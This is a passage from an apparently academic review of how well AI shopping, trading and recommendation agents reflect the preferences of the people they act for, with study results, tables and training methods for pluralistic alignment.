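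Two of the comparisons described earlier suggest that post-training may widen the gap between how well models follow stated preferences and how well they follow implied ones. Wang, Li and Chen found that Llama responded much more strongly to a blunt instruction to be bold or cautious after post-training than before it. Sorensen and colleagues found that tuned models were often worse than base models at predicting a person's next answer from earlier ones. If both patterns hold for purchases, post-training would make an agent follow a buyer's $40 limit more closely when the buyer states it, but less closely when the agent has to infer it from past purchases. Neither study separated preference tuning from supervised fine-tuning or asked the models to buy anything.

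## Agents that choose and trade for real people

When researchers write a principal's preferences themselves, they know what the agent should do with them. A real person's preferences first have to reach the agent through an interview, a written plan or a record of past choices, and much can get lost. In four recent research projects, agents chose or traded for real people, but they had different jobs. Some had to guess what a person liked, some followed a bargaining plan the person had written, and some received an asking price. That may be why the results seem to conflict, with agents flattening people's tastes in some tests and pushing people's outcomes further apart in another.

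### Guessing what people like

In the Facebook experiment described earlier, Matz and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between pages that 1,000 users already followed. They counted a set of choices as distinctive if its pages had few followers. In their data, which came from an app that ran from 2007 to 2012, Eminem's page had 12,353 followers and Edith Piaf's had 69.

A generic agent with no information about the user made choices 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than the baseline. A personalized agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a 20-line summary of the user's status updates. Its choices were only 0.08 standard deviations less distinctive than the baseline.

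The researchers also measured how evenly the chosen pages were spread over categories such as music and sports:

evenness = −Σ p log p ÷ log k

Here p is the share of choices in a category and k is the number of categories. With six categories, twelve choices score 1 if two fall in each category, 0.39 if six fall in each of two categories, and 0 if all fall in one. The generic agent lowered this score by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalized agent by 0.31. On a measure based on the personalities of each page's followers, the personalized agent's choices were slightly less varied than the baseline, but the generic agent's were slightly more varied.

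The baseline was a random pick from each pair. Following two pages shows that a user likes both, but not which one the user would choose, so the experiment had no human decisions to compare with the agents'. Suppose a user would choose the more popular page in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random pick. An agent that chose it in 55% would count as less distinctive than the baseline, even though it would choose popular pages less often than the user. Matz and colleagues say that the baseline describes the user's tastes without an agent and does not reconstruct the user's decisions.

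The design could also understate an agent's effect. Each user already followed every page the agent could choose from, so even the generic agent could not pick anything foreign to the user's tastes. An agent free to recommend any Facebook page might shift people's choices much more.

Some of the difference between the two agents may come from how the researchers worded the questions. They asked the generic agent which page it would recommend, but they asked the personalized agent which page the user would prefer and told it to think carefully.

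### Agents compared with people's own choices

The same paper reports another experiment that avoids the baseline problem, because the participants made their own choices. The 348 participants browsed catalogs of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and picked 10 to 15 items from each, for a total of 12,097 choices. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then picked the same number of items. One agent knew nothing about the person. The others received a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history, the person's own picks from that catalog, or both. Agents that had seen the person's picks had to choose from the rest of the catalog.

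The table shows how many standard deviations each set of choices was from a random selection. Distinctiveness again means low popularity, based on outside sources such as the number of ratings on Goodreads. Variety of content measures how much the items' descriptions differed in meaning.

| Who chose | Distinctiveness | Spread across categories | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people themselves | −0.63 | −0.36 | −0.46 |
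| Agent with no information | −2.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Agent with a summary of the person's chats | −0.15 | −0.37 | −0.62 |
| Agent with the person's own picks | −0.76 | −0.39 | −0.72 |
| Agent with both | −0.19 | −0.38 | −0.43 |

People like popular things too, which casts doubt on the Facebook result for personalized agents. If users even slightly prefer the more popular of the pages they follow, a loss of 0.08 standard deviations relative to a random pick may not be a real loss. That preference is probably weaker on Facebook than in the catalogs, since the users had already chosen every page on offer.

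The agent with no information chose items that were far more popular than the ones people chose. Its prompt was the same for everyone, apart from the number of items to pick, so it could not distinguish between people. Its choices show the model's default, a varied list of well-known titles.

The agent with the chat summary made the opposite error, choosing less popular items than the people it represented did, possibly because chat histories overrepresent unusual interests. Someone who asks ChatGPT about beekeeping may still want to watch a popular film.

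Matz and colleagues conclude that personalization keeps people distinct from one another but narrows each person's range. The catalog results only partly support this. The agent with the chat summary chose items with less varied content than people did, but spread them about as evenly across categories. The agent with both kinds of information made more distinctive choices than people did, and its choices were about as varied on both measures, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

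Picking one item at a time reduced variety much more. It lowered the spread across categories for every agent, and for the agent with the person's own picks, the figure fell from −0.39 to −1.72. Here the researchers added each pick to the record the agent used for its next decision, so if the agent picked a thriller, that counted as evidence that the person liked thrillers. An agent that shops for someone over several months could easily build up the same kind of record.

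Distinctiveness did not follow this pattern. According to the paper, picking one at a time worsened the loss of distinctiveness, but the agent with the person's own picks became more distinctive, moving from −0.76 to −0.31.

The order of the catalog hardly affected the participants' own choices. Some people saw it in random order, some in an order ChatGPT chose for a general audience, and some in an order ChatGPT chose for them personally. The only clear difference was a small one in distinctiveness between the random and personal orders. Everyone could still see all 150 items and choose for themselves, a protection they would lose if an agent made the choice.

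### Whether the right people get the unusual choices

These averages are weak evidence of whether differences between people carry over to their agents' choices. An agent that picked the same twelve obscure films for all 348 people would score as highly distinctive on the popularity measure. Matz and colleagues therefore also checked whether people who made unusual or varied choices had agents that did the same.

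For most of the personalized agents, there was little relationship. The main exception was the agent that saw the person's own picks, especially when it chose all the items at once. About a dozen picks from the same catalog were a better guide to how adventurous someone was than a summary of up to 227,000 tokens of that person's chat messages.

The test compares only how popular or varied two sets of films are, so an agent could pass by choosing obscure Westerns for someone who likes obscure musicals. To find out whether an agent knows what a person wants, researchers have to compare preferences between particular items.

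Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) made that comparison with books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each person's agent then traded with other people's agents to try to get everyone a book they would enjoy. The employees also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared each ranking with the one the person's agent produced.

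The agent's ranking of the ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of the 45 pairs, compared with 50% by chance (Kendall's tau = 0.22). The agent would therefore have picked the book its principal liked less in 39% of choices between two of them.

Anthropic considers the match between the agents' rankings and the employees' own surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But if most of the employees liked the same few books, much of the match may have come from shared taste. Also scoring each agent against the other employees' rankings would show how much it had learned about the employee it represented.

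The agents traded well, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about the participants. With so little information, rational shrinkage toward typical preferences would also make the agents' rankings alike. A longer interview would help to distinguish this effect from a default learned in training.

### Different results from the same goal

Bargaining gives people more control, because they can tell an agent what to do as well as what they like. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for two agents, one to buy a used Toyota Camry and one to sell it. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between left both better off. At $21,000, for example, the seller gained $3,000 and the buyer $1,000.

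Each person's bonus was the average gain of their two agents divided by 1,000, so an average gain of $2,000 earned $2. People could simulate negotiations as often as they wanted before submitting their instructions. The researchers also had people negotiate directly with each other over the same car.

*Agentic Interactions* reports that the agents' deals varied, if anything, more than the people's. If a shared model made agents bargain alike, their deals should have varied less, and most of the remaining variation should have been chance. The vendor blog Ellmo (2026), describing a study of this design, says that hundreds of people took part, that the agents' deals were 16.5% more dispersed, and that about 73% of the variation in who got the better deal depended on who had written the prompt.

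Imas and colleagues found that a numerical summary of the prompts' text explained 63% of the variation in outcomes, while the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%. The agents had no information about their writers' gender or personality, so these traits could affect a deal only through the prompts. Some traits had the opposite effect to the one they had when people bargained in person.

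This is strong evidence that agents that share a model can get very different results. It is much weaker evidence that they transmit people's preferences, because the researchers gave everyone the same goal of gaining as much as possible. They did this so that differences in taste, including attitudes to risk, should not affect the outcomes. They attribute much of the variation to what they call machine fluency, the ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue one's own goal.

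When all the principals value the car identically, the transmission slope can't be calculated because there is no variation to transmit. Suppose two buyers could each get the car from the dealer for $22,000. One writes a good prompt and pays $19,000, and the other writes a poor one and pays $21,000. Their agents have not been homogenized, but the $2,000 difference reflects the buyers' prompts rather than anything they wanted. This kind of dispersion makes an agent less faithful to its principal, as the random pick does in the ticket example.

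Some of the dispersion may still reflect preferences. Even with a bonus of a few dollars at stake, a cautious person may tell the agent to settle early, and someone who cares about fairness may ask for an even split. The link with personality fits both explanations, since a person who hates haggling might write a soft prompt on purpose or might not know how to write a tough one. To separate the two, researchers could show people what a stranger's prompt would have earned them and let them adopt it. People who switched probably lacked skill, while those who kept a less profitable prompt may have preferred how it bargained.

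The figures also don't establish whether agents amplify the differences between people, as the paper suggests they may. Suppose the variance of the deals people made in person is 100. If the 16.5% refers to the standard deviation, the variance of the agents' deals is 1.165² × 100, or about 136. Differences between prompt writers would account for 73% of that, or 99, which is about as large as all the variation in the human negotiations. Chance and other influences would account for the remaining 37. But some of the human variation must also be due to chance, so agents could still have amplified the part due to differences between people.

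### Asking prices and bargaining style

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents acting for people who wanted different things and named their own prices. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would buy or sell, their prices, and how their agents should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled over the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents listed over 500 items and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

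Some employees told their agents to be friendly because they would be dealing with colleagues, while others told them to bargain hard. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more for the items they sold, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. Once the researchers accounted for those asking prices, the effect of the aggressive instructions was not significant.

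The sale prices partly reflected the asking prices. Dividing $6 by $26 suggests that each extra dollar in the asking price went with about 23 cents more in the sale price. This ratio doesn't measure how much of a difference in sellers' valuations reached the sale price, because the sale price also depends on the buyer, people who ask for more may own better things, and an asking price is usually higher than the least a seller would accept. An agent could represent a seller's valuation perfectly and still have to settle for less than the asking price.

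The result for bargaining style is less certain than it looks. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, so the researchers could compare the prices that the two models got for the same item. But each person's instructions stayed the same in all four runs, so to measure the effect of an aggressive instruction, the researchers had to compare different people selling different things. This makes an effect of a few dollars much harder to detect.

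The choice of model did have an effect of that size. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the average price was $20.05. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. These differences suggest that Opus bargains better, but they don't show that the two models valued the bike differently.

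If bargaining style really made no difference, the agents' deals failed to reflect something their principals cared about. A seller who would rather keep an item than sell it cheaply is making a different trade-off from one who wants to please a colleague. Agents that get both sellers the same price have not followed that part of their instructions.

The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character while bargaining for the folding bike, whose price fell from $75 to $65 in that run. A cowboy's voice describes how the agent should write, but "negotiate hard" doesn't specify how many dollars to hold out for. The agent has to choose that number, and if it uses its default, two people with different ideas of hard bargaining will get the same result.

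Participants did not reliably notice when they had the weaker agent. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. Participants rated the fairness of deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. If people can't tell when an agent gets them a worse price, they may also not notice when an agent applies the same default to everyone.

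One agent bought the person it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly, but in ten minutes of conversation it had not learned that he had that snowboard, and a second one is worth little. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, and less experienced users might leave out more of what their agents need to know.

### Why the studies disagree

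Both Anthropic studies found that the model mattered more than the instructions, whereas Imas and colleagues found that prompts explained most of the variation and that better models made little difference. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of this disagreement. The car negotiators in Imas and colleagues' study wrote whole strategies, had money at stake and could test their prompts before submitting them. In Anthropic's office market, the style instructions came from a short interview, and nobody could revise them after seeing the agent bargain.

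In the book market, Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the models and the instructions itself, and the model still made more difference to how well an agent negotiated. The weak comparison between instructions in the office market therefore cannot be the full explanation. This result concerns bargaining skill more than taste, because an instruction that barely affects the price can still affect which book a person gets.

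The studies are easier to reconcile if we look at what people left for the agent to decide. When people set an asking price, higher asking prices went with higher sale prices. Detailed strategies tell the agent how to respond to offers, so the outcome reflects differences between the people who write them, including differences in writing skill that are unrelated to what they want. A general request to bargain hard leaves the agent to decide how much to concede each time, and people who made that request did no better than others. When the agent has only people's tastes to go on, the result depends on whether it has relevant evidence of them, such as their earlier choices of films when it has to choose a film.

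For an agent buying concert tickets, this means that "pay no more than $130" should distinguish buyers much better than "get me a good deal". It also means that a market can contain both kinds of failure at once. Two buyers with different tastes may get the same seat because neither described what they like, and others who share a taste may pay different prices because some write better instructions.

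None of the four projects compared a model before and after preference tuning, so they can't show that it caused any of these results. Opus and Haiku differ in much more than preference tuning. Matz and colleagues used two finished OpenAI models, and they attribute the preference for popular choices to language models' tendency to select what is statistically likely. That tendency could come from pretraining, since famous films appear more often in text than obscure ones. The typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues measured in human judgments would also push a tuned model toward popular films, so either could explain why an agent recommends them.

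Researchers could run the stage-by-stage comparison described earlier without new interviews, because the book market already has people's rankings and their conversations with Claude. They could give those conversations to open models from each stage of training and see whether the models' agreement with each person's ranking fell after preference tuning.

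## Training models to express a range of views

The film-picking agents that knew nothing about their principals recommended well-known titles to everyone. One possible remedy is to train models to express a wider range of views. This might help a principal such as Ana, depending on whether the extra range appears within a single answer, between answers to different people, or between repeated answers to the same person.

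In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define a form of pluralism for each case. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to answer this way with RLHF. Overton pluralism suits advice and could help when an agent shows Ana her options, but the agent can't use it to decide which seat to buy.

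When asked, a steerable model gives answers that faithfully reflect a particular value, school of thought or group. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of buyers would pick the seat near the stage, the model picks it on 60% of runs. Such a model is useful for simulating a population or trying out a survey.

An agent that acts for one principal needs a steerable model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalization as steerable pluralism because it steers the model toward one user's values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which treats organizations as principals, also favors steerable pluralism and stresses that the model should adopt an organization's policy, not just imitate its results. In one domain, models that differed greatly in how well they followed the policy had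 similar accuracy. Tests of agents should therefore include principals who disagree with the model's default.

### Matching the population or the person

Suppose 60% of principals want the seat near the stage and 40% want the one at the side. An agent that picks at random in those proportions matches a principal who wants the stage seat 60% of the time and one who wants the side seat 40% of the time. Its overall match rate is

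0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

| How the agent chooses | Match for the 60% | Match for the 40% | Overall match |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, in population proportions | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Always the majority's seat | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| The seat its own principal wants | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The random agents reproduce the population's split exactly, yet they represent individuals less accurately than agents that ignore the minority. If the majority's share is p, the random agents' match rate is lower by (1 − p) × (2p − 1), which is positive for any uneven split.

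Random choice can still do more good than always siding with the majority. In the earlier example, where the minority had much more to gain, giving everyone the majority's seat produced $300 of benefit. Drawing at random would produce $980 on average, and following each principal would produce $2,300. Sorensen and colleagues caution that randomness is undesirable where a model's behavior needs tight control, and spending someone's money is surely such a case.

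A distribution is more useful to an agent as a belief than as a rule for choosing. Suppose the wrong seat would cost a buyer $50, and answering a question would be $2 worth of trouble. An agent that is 60% sure which seat the buyer wants expects to lose $20 by guessing, so it should ask. If tuning has made it 98% sure on the same evidence, it expects to lose only $1 and buys without asking. In their paper on Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues argue that agents need calibrated beliefs for this reason. When a calibrated model is 60% confident in its answers, about 60% of them are right.

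### Raising the temperature

Raising a model's sampling temperature is the simplest way to make its output more varied, and it requires no training. At temperature t, the software raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 therefore moves probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones.

Raising the sampling temperature does little for a view that tuning has nearly eliminated. For the model that turned a 60–40 split among annotators into 98–2, a temperature of 1.4 would raise the minority's seat from about 2% of recommendations to 5%, assuming one token determines which seat it recommends. With an 80–20 split and a β of 0.1, the same temperature would raise the minority's answer from one in a million to about one in 20,000.

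Higher temperatures could bring back more of the minority's answers, but they would ruin longer text. If at each step one sensible token has a probability of 99.9% and 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1%, a temperature of 1.4 raises the unsuitable tokens' share to about 5%. In a 100-token response, the chance of at least one unsuitable token then rises from 10% to 99%. Real models have many sensible options at most steps, but the effect is similar. When Slocum and colleagues used this temperature to sample two-sentence stories about a doctor from a DPO-trained model, one story broke down into fragments of code and non-words.

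The variety that a higher temperature adds is also unrelated to the principal's preferences. If an agent picks its principal's preferred seat 98% of the time, raising the temperature to 1.4 increases its error rate from 2% to 5%.

### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues' alternative, soft preference learning, increases variety through training. It relies on the fact that the KL divergence combines two quantities:

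KL divergence = cross-entropy − entropy

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses. Cross-entropy is low when the model writes responses that the starting model also finds probable. Standard preference tuning gives both the same weight, β. Soft preference learning gives entropy its own weight, α, and trains the model to maximize

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

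When there are two possible answers, the best policy is

odds after tuning = (odds before tuning)^(β/α) × (annotators' odds)^(1/α)

If α equals β, this is the standard result. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A, the starting model gives A and B equally often, and β is 0.1. The tuned model gives A 98% of the time when α is 0.1, 88% when it is 0.2, 69% when it is 0.5 and 60% when it is 1. The method also reduces the influence of the starting model's bias. If the starting model favors B nine to one, the tuned model gives A 55% of the time when α is 1 and β is 0.1, close to the annotators' 60%.

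The ratio α/β acts like a temperature on whole responses. It makes unlikely responses more likely but keeps all responses in the same order of probability, so a garbled response stays less likely than a coherent one, and the tuned model's most likely answer stays the most likely.

Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a public preference dataset and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. In all nine pairings, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature, and in six it also beat DPO combined with techniques that discard improbable tokens. On the hardest school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, their method solved more than standard DPO or DPO with a raised temperature, but standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

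Quality eventually fell as α rose, and the best results came from settings between the standard method and full proportional representation. Slocum and colleagues suggest that random errors in the annotations may partly explain this, since a model that reproduces annotators' proportions also reproduces their mistakes.

### Matching the annotators' preferences

Xiao and colleagues go further by removing the starting model from the objective altogether. Their preference-matching regularization trains the model to maximize

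average reward + entropy

This is soft preference learning with an α of 1 and a β of 0. The objective is highest when the model gives each response y a probability of exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all responses, by the same argument as for standard RLHF. A reward model that has learned a 60–40 split therefore produces a tuned model with the same split, whatever the starting odds. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other penalty based only on a response's probability achieves this, apart from extra terms that leave the optimum unchanged.

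The plain version produced unnatural text. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next token, was 2,344 for the small OPT-1.3B model, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. This is probably because nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless. Even if each gets almost no probability, together they can take most of it, especially since the reward model has not learned to score them. The researchers therefore made a conditional version, which applies the new penalty only to responses that are reasonably probable under the starting model and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

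To test it, they generated pairs of responses and measured how far the tuned model's relative probabilities were from the reward model's, where 0 is a perfect match. The conditional version lowered this divergence by about 30% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68), but both models remained well short of a match.

The Llama figures are for a β of 1. At 0.1, a more common value, the method reduced the divergence from 1.53 to 1.33, or about 13%. At a β of 1, the version with the lowest divergence wrote responses more than twice as long as those from standard RLHF. Its output also had lower entropy (0.79 compared with 1.05), so matching the reward model more closely did not make the output more varied by that measure.

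Matching annotators is also the wrong goal for many prompts. If 10% of annotators prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, the model shouldn't give that answer 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues want proportional answers only for prompts where the response depends on opinion or preference, so a developer has to identify those prompts.

### Choosing the mix of views

Stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues propose, includes a step for identifying them. It also lets the developer choose the mix of views instead of taking it from the annotators. The training objective is standard RLHF with a second penalty, which grows as the model's mix of views departs from the target. If λ is the weight of this penalty, the best share for each view is proportional to

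(share under standard RLHF)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w, where w = λ ÷ (λ + β)

This is a geometric mix of the tuned and target distributions. Suppose standard RLHF would produce a 98–2 split and the target is 60–40. With equal penalty weights, w is one half, and the odds become the square root of 49 × 1.5, or about 8.6. That is a split of roughly 90–10, whereas simple averaging would give 79–21. Making λ nine times as large as β gives about 68–32.

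Dierking and colleagues prove that the extra penalty changes only how often each view appears. The relative probabilities of responses that express the same view stay as they were under standard RLHF, so the model can still learn to argue each view well. The less rewarded view keeps some probability however small β becomes, if λ stays fixed and the target includes that view, but this probability can be tiny when the difference in reward is large.

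In training, one AI judge picks the prompts relevant to the disagreement, and another rates several responses to each on a scale between the two sides. The method then compares the combined ratings from all the prompts with the target. A model could therefore reach a 60–40 target by always taking one side on 60% of the questions and the other on the rest. The researchers think a mix across prompts is arguably the more natural goal, but it would not help two principals who ask the same question and want different answers.

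The only test of the method so far is preliminary. In two experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method moved the mix of views on one cultural dimension closer to its target, and ordinary rewards pushed the model toward one side of a different dimension. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method preserves steerability, and they suggest combining it with the recognition training that restored steerability in their other experiments.

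### Matching people without preference tuning

Supervised training can also bring the variety in a model's answers closer to that in a population's. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the chance that two answers to the same question match. Before fine-tuning, three of four instruction-tuned models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as survey respondents did. After training on enough survey answers, all four came close to the human rate on three large surveys.

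This measure doesn't track who gets which answer. In a population split 60–40, two people drawn at random agree 52% of the time, which is also how often the random agent matches its principal. If a model gave the minority view 60% of the time, its answers would also coincide 52% of the time, but it would match its principals only 48% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can also reward variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to answer the same prompt in several numbered roles, rewarding sufficiently good answers for differing from the others. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave 40 different shades, more than twice as many as before training. The role numbers don't correspond to people, so an agent would need another way to determine which role suits Ana.

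Sorensen and colleagues designed Spectrum Tuning to make a model's answers cover the range found in a population and also depend on the person. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, emphasizing sets of answers that each came from one person. Each training sequence contains examples in random order, preceded by a description of the task that they sometimes leave out. The model learns to predict the outputs, such as a person's answers, but not the questions or the description.

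One method can serve both aims because the model has more of a person's answers to work from as the sequence goes on. When it predicts the first answer, it has only the description, so its best prediction matches the distribution of people's answers. By the tenth, it has nine answers from the same person and does best by using them to narrow its prediction. Training on the first answer alone made the models worse at learning from later examples.

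The table adds Spectrum-tuned models to the World Values Survey test described earlier, in which a model predicts a person's next answer from their previous ones. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, accuracy | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
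| Gemma 3 12B, calibration error | 1.5 | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, accuracy | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, calibration error | 2.0 | 19.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, calibration error | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Spectrum Tuning improved calibration greatly over ordinary instruction tuning, but accuracy only modestly. In 15 comparisons on tasks from sources not used in training, it was as accurate as the base model in ten, more accurate in three and less accurate in two. It therefore mostly preserves the base model's ability to adapt to a person. For an agent, the main benefit might be that better calibration helps it decide when to ask the person it represents.

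The method also made the models' answers more varied. Given only a task description and sampled 100 times, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma produced an average of 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 from the instruction-tuned version. It still produced more different valid answers when the researchers chose the best temperature for each model.

Sorensen and colleagues started from base models, but starting from instruction-tuned versions worked nearly as well by most measures, so these abilities can evidently be restored after ordinary post-training. But Spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard capability tests, and they often failed to follow precise requirements such as "in five words". An agent with that weakness might reflect Ana's tastes better but still exceed her $40 limit.

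### Asking for several answers

A user who can't retrain a model can still use verbalized sampling, the technique described earlier in which Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several responses and their probabilities. They argue that tuning pushes a model toward the most typical response to each prompt. When a user asks for one joke, that response is the most typical joke, but when the user asks for a distribution of jokes, it is a varied list that resembles what the model learned in pretraining.

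When asked directly to name a US state, models kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet stated probabilities for all 50 states, they closely followed how often each state appears in a public collection of pretraining text. The variety recovered this way therefore reflects how often people write about something, which may differ from how many people want it.

The researchers also measured the diversity of a 70-billion-parameter model's responses on a poetry task at different stages of post-training. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, but with verbalized sampling it stayed at around 30% after both stages. Preference tuning had made some of the variety harder to elicit without removing it. In creative writing, larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from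 verbalized sampling as smaller ones did.

The method may work just as well without the stated probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that it performs about the same as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of them when it could give up to 100 answers, and 87% when it also had to state probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92% without probabilities and 94% with them.

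An agent with a list of possibilities still has to choose what to do. If the model lists $40, $80 and $120 as equally likely limits for a buyer, drawing one at random repeats the random pick from the ticket example. The agent would do better to ask the buyer, because the possible limits are so far apart.

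## Fitting an agent to one principal

When an agent's guesses about a buyer's limit vary widely, the simplest remedy is to ask the buyer, because that doesn't require changing the model. But people soon tire of questions. Someone bidding on combinations of six items may value each of the 63 possible combinations differently, and few people would want to state all those values.

### Asking fewer questions

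Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tried to shorten the questioning in an auction of this kind. Each person talks only to an agent, which they call a proxy, and the proxy bids for that person. A bid is a list of bundles with a value for each. The auction repeats three steps:

1. The auctioneer collects a bid from every proxy, then finds the allocation with the highest total value and prices to match.
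2. Each proxy reports whether its person is satisfied with the offered bundle at those prices.
3. If anyone is dissatisfied, that person's proxy revises its bid and the auctioneer starts again.

Before revising a bid, a proxy can ask its person two kinds of structured question. In a demand query, it offers a bundle at the current prices and asks whether the person would prefer another. In a value query, it asks how much a bundle is worth to them. Suppose a bidder responds to a demand query by choosing a tablet, a stylus and headphones, and says the three are worth $260. A traditional proxy then asks about the bundle with one item removed at a time. If the bundle is still worth $260 without the headphones but only $200 without the stylus, the proxy records a value of $260 for the tablet and stylus together.

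Huang and colleagues compared this proxy with three that run on a language model. The table shows how many interactions with each person the auction needed to reach 75% efficiency, meaning the winners' bundles were worth 75% of the highest possible total.

| Proxy | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Traditional | About 10 |
| Model picks the questions | About 10 |
| Model picks the questions and estimates the missing values | 4 |
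| Same, after one open question about the person's preferences | 2 |

Letting the model choose the structured questions did not reduce the number of interactions. The reduction came from estimating the missing values and from one answer in ordinary language. A hybrid proxy that later switched to traditional questions while phasing out its estimates eventually learned each bidder's values exactly, but it needed about ten more interactions than the traditional proxy to do so.

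After two interactions, however, most of the 63 values are the model's own estimates, so its default valuations can return. The proxy also multiplies each estimate by 0.75 to avoid bidding too much. Even if the estimates were perfect, the proxies for two people who valued a bundle at $40 and $80 would report $30 and $60, a transmission slope of 0.75.

This compression protects the bidders, because the auctioneer quotes each person a price equal to the value their own proxy has reported for the bundle. If a proxy reported every value exactly, its bidder would pay full value and gain nothing. Huang and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, but real bidders would have a reason to understate how much they value a bundle.

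GPT-4o mini simulated all 27 bidders in the experiment, working from written descriptions that contained explicit dollar values. The same model also ran the proxies, which probably made the bidders' values easier to estimate. Gemini 1.5 Flash derived similar values from the same descriptions, so the valuations were not specific to one model. But real people can have tastes that no model would guess, and they may describe those tastes much less clearly.

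### Correcting the agent's answers

A developer can also leave the agent's questions alone and correct its answers. The first step is to fit the constant a and the slope b of the transmission model on choices where the principals' valuations are known. The developer then runs the equation backward on new answers:

principal's valuation = (agent's valuation − a) ÷ b

Suppose a is $48 and b is 0.4. If Ben's agent reports $80, the corrected figure is (80 − 48) ÷ 0.4, or $80. If Ana's agent reports $64, the corrected figure is $40. Both match what the buyers would pay. But the correction also divides errors by 0.4, so a $4 error becomes a $10 error. If b were 0, every agent would report $48 plus or minus random error, and no formula could recover the differences between buyers.

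When the errors are large, full inversion does more harm than good. If the agents' typical error were $13, multiplying their distances from the average by 2.5 would give corrected valuations that are off by about $33, as much as the weak clues in the earlier shrinkage example. The most accurate linear estimate multiplies those distances by about 1.26, which restores only half of the original differences, as in that example.

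A linear correction to the agents' answers on one question also can't change how well those answers correlate with their principals'. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tried several corrections on twins that answered a personality questionnaire. Adjusting the average answer to each question removed most of the difference between the twins' average trait scores and people's, but had little effect on how well the twins' answers tracked individuals. Reshaping the twins' answers to match the human distribution lowered the correlations.

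A better correction needs more information about the person. In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) take this information from the person's answers to other questions. They used GPT-4.1 mini to build twins of 500 people who had rated many films, then predicted those people's ratings of 250 further films. For each film, the method uses the twins to learn how its ratings relate to those of the other 249. For instance, it might find that twins who like one space film tend to like another. It then applies that pattern to the person's real ratings of the other films.

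The twins' predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with people's ratings. Adding the person's other ratings to the prompt raised this to 0.41, while the best version of the correction reached 0.52. Both methods had the same ratings, so the model apparently didn't use all the useful information in its prompt. The result also means that the twins' predictions can be inaccurate for individuals and still help, as long as tastes that go together in people also tend to go together in the twins.

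Few shoppers leave such a detailed record. Fan and colleagues chose the users and films with the fewest missing ratings, and even then 22% of the test ratings were missing. An agent would need Ana's valuations of many other concerts to price a ticket for her this way.

### Writing a preference into the model

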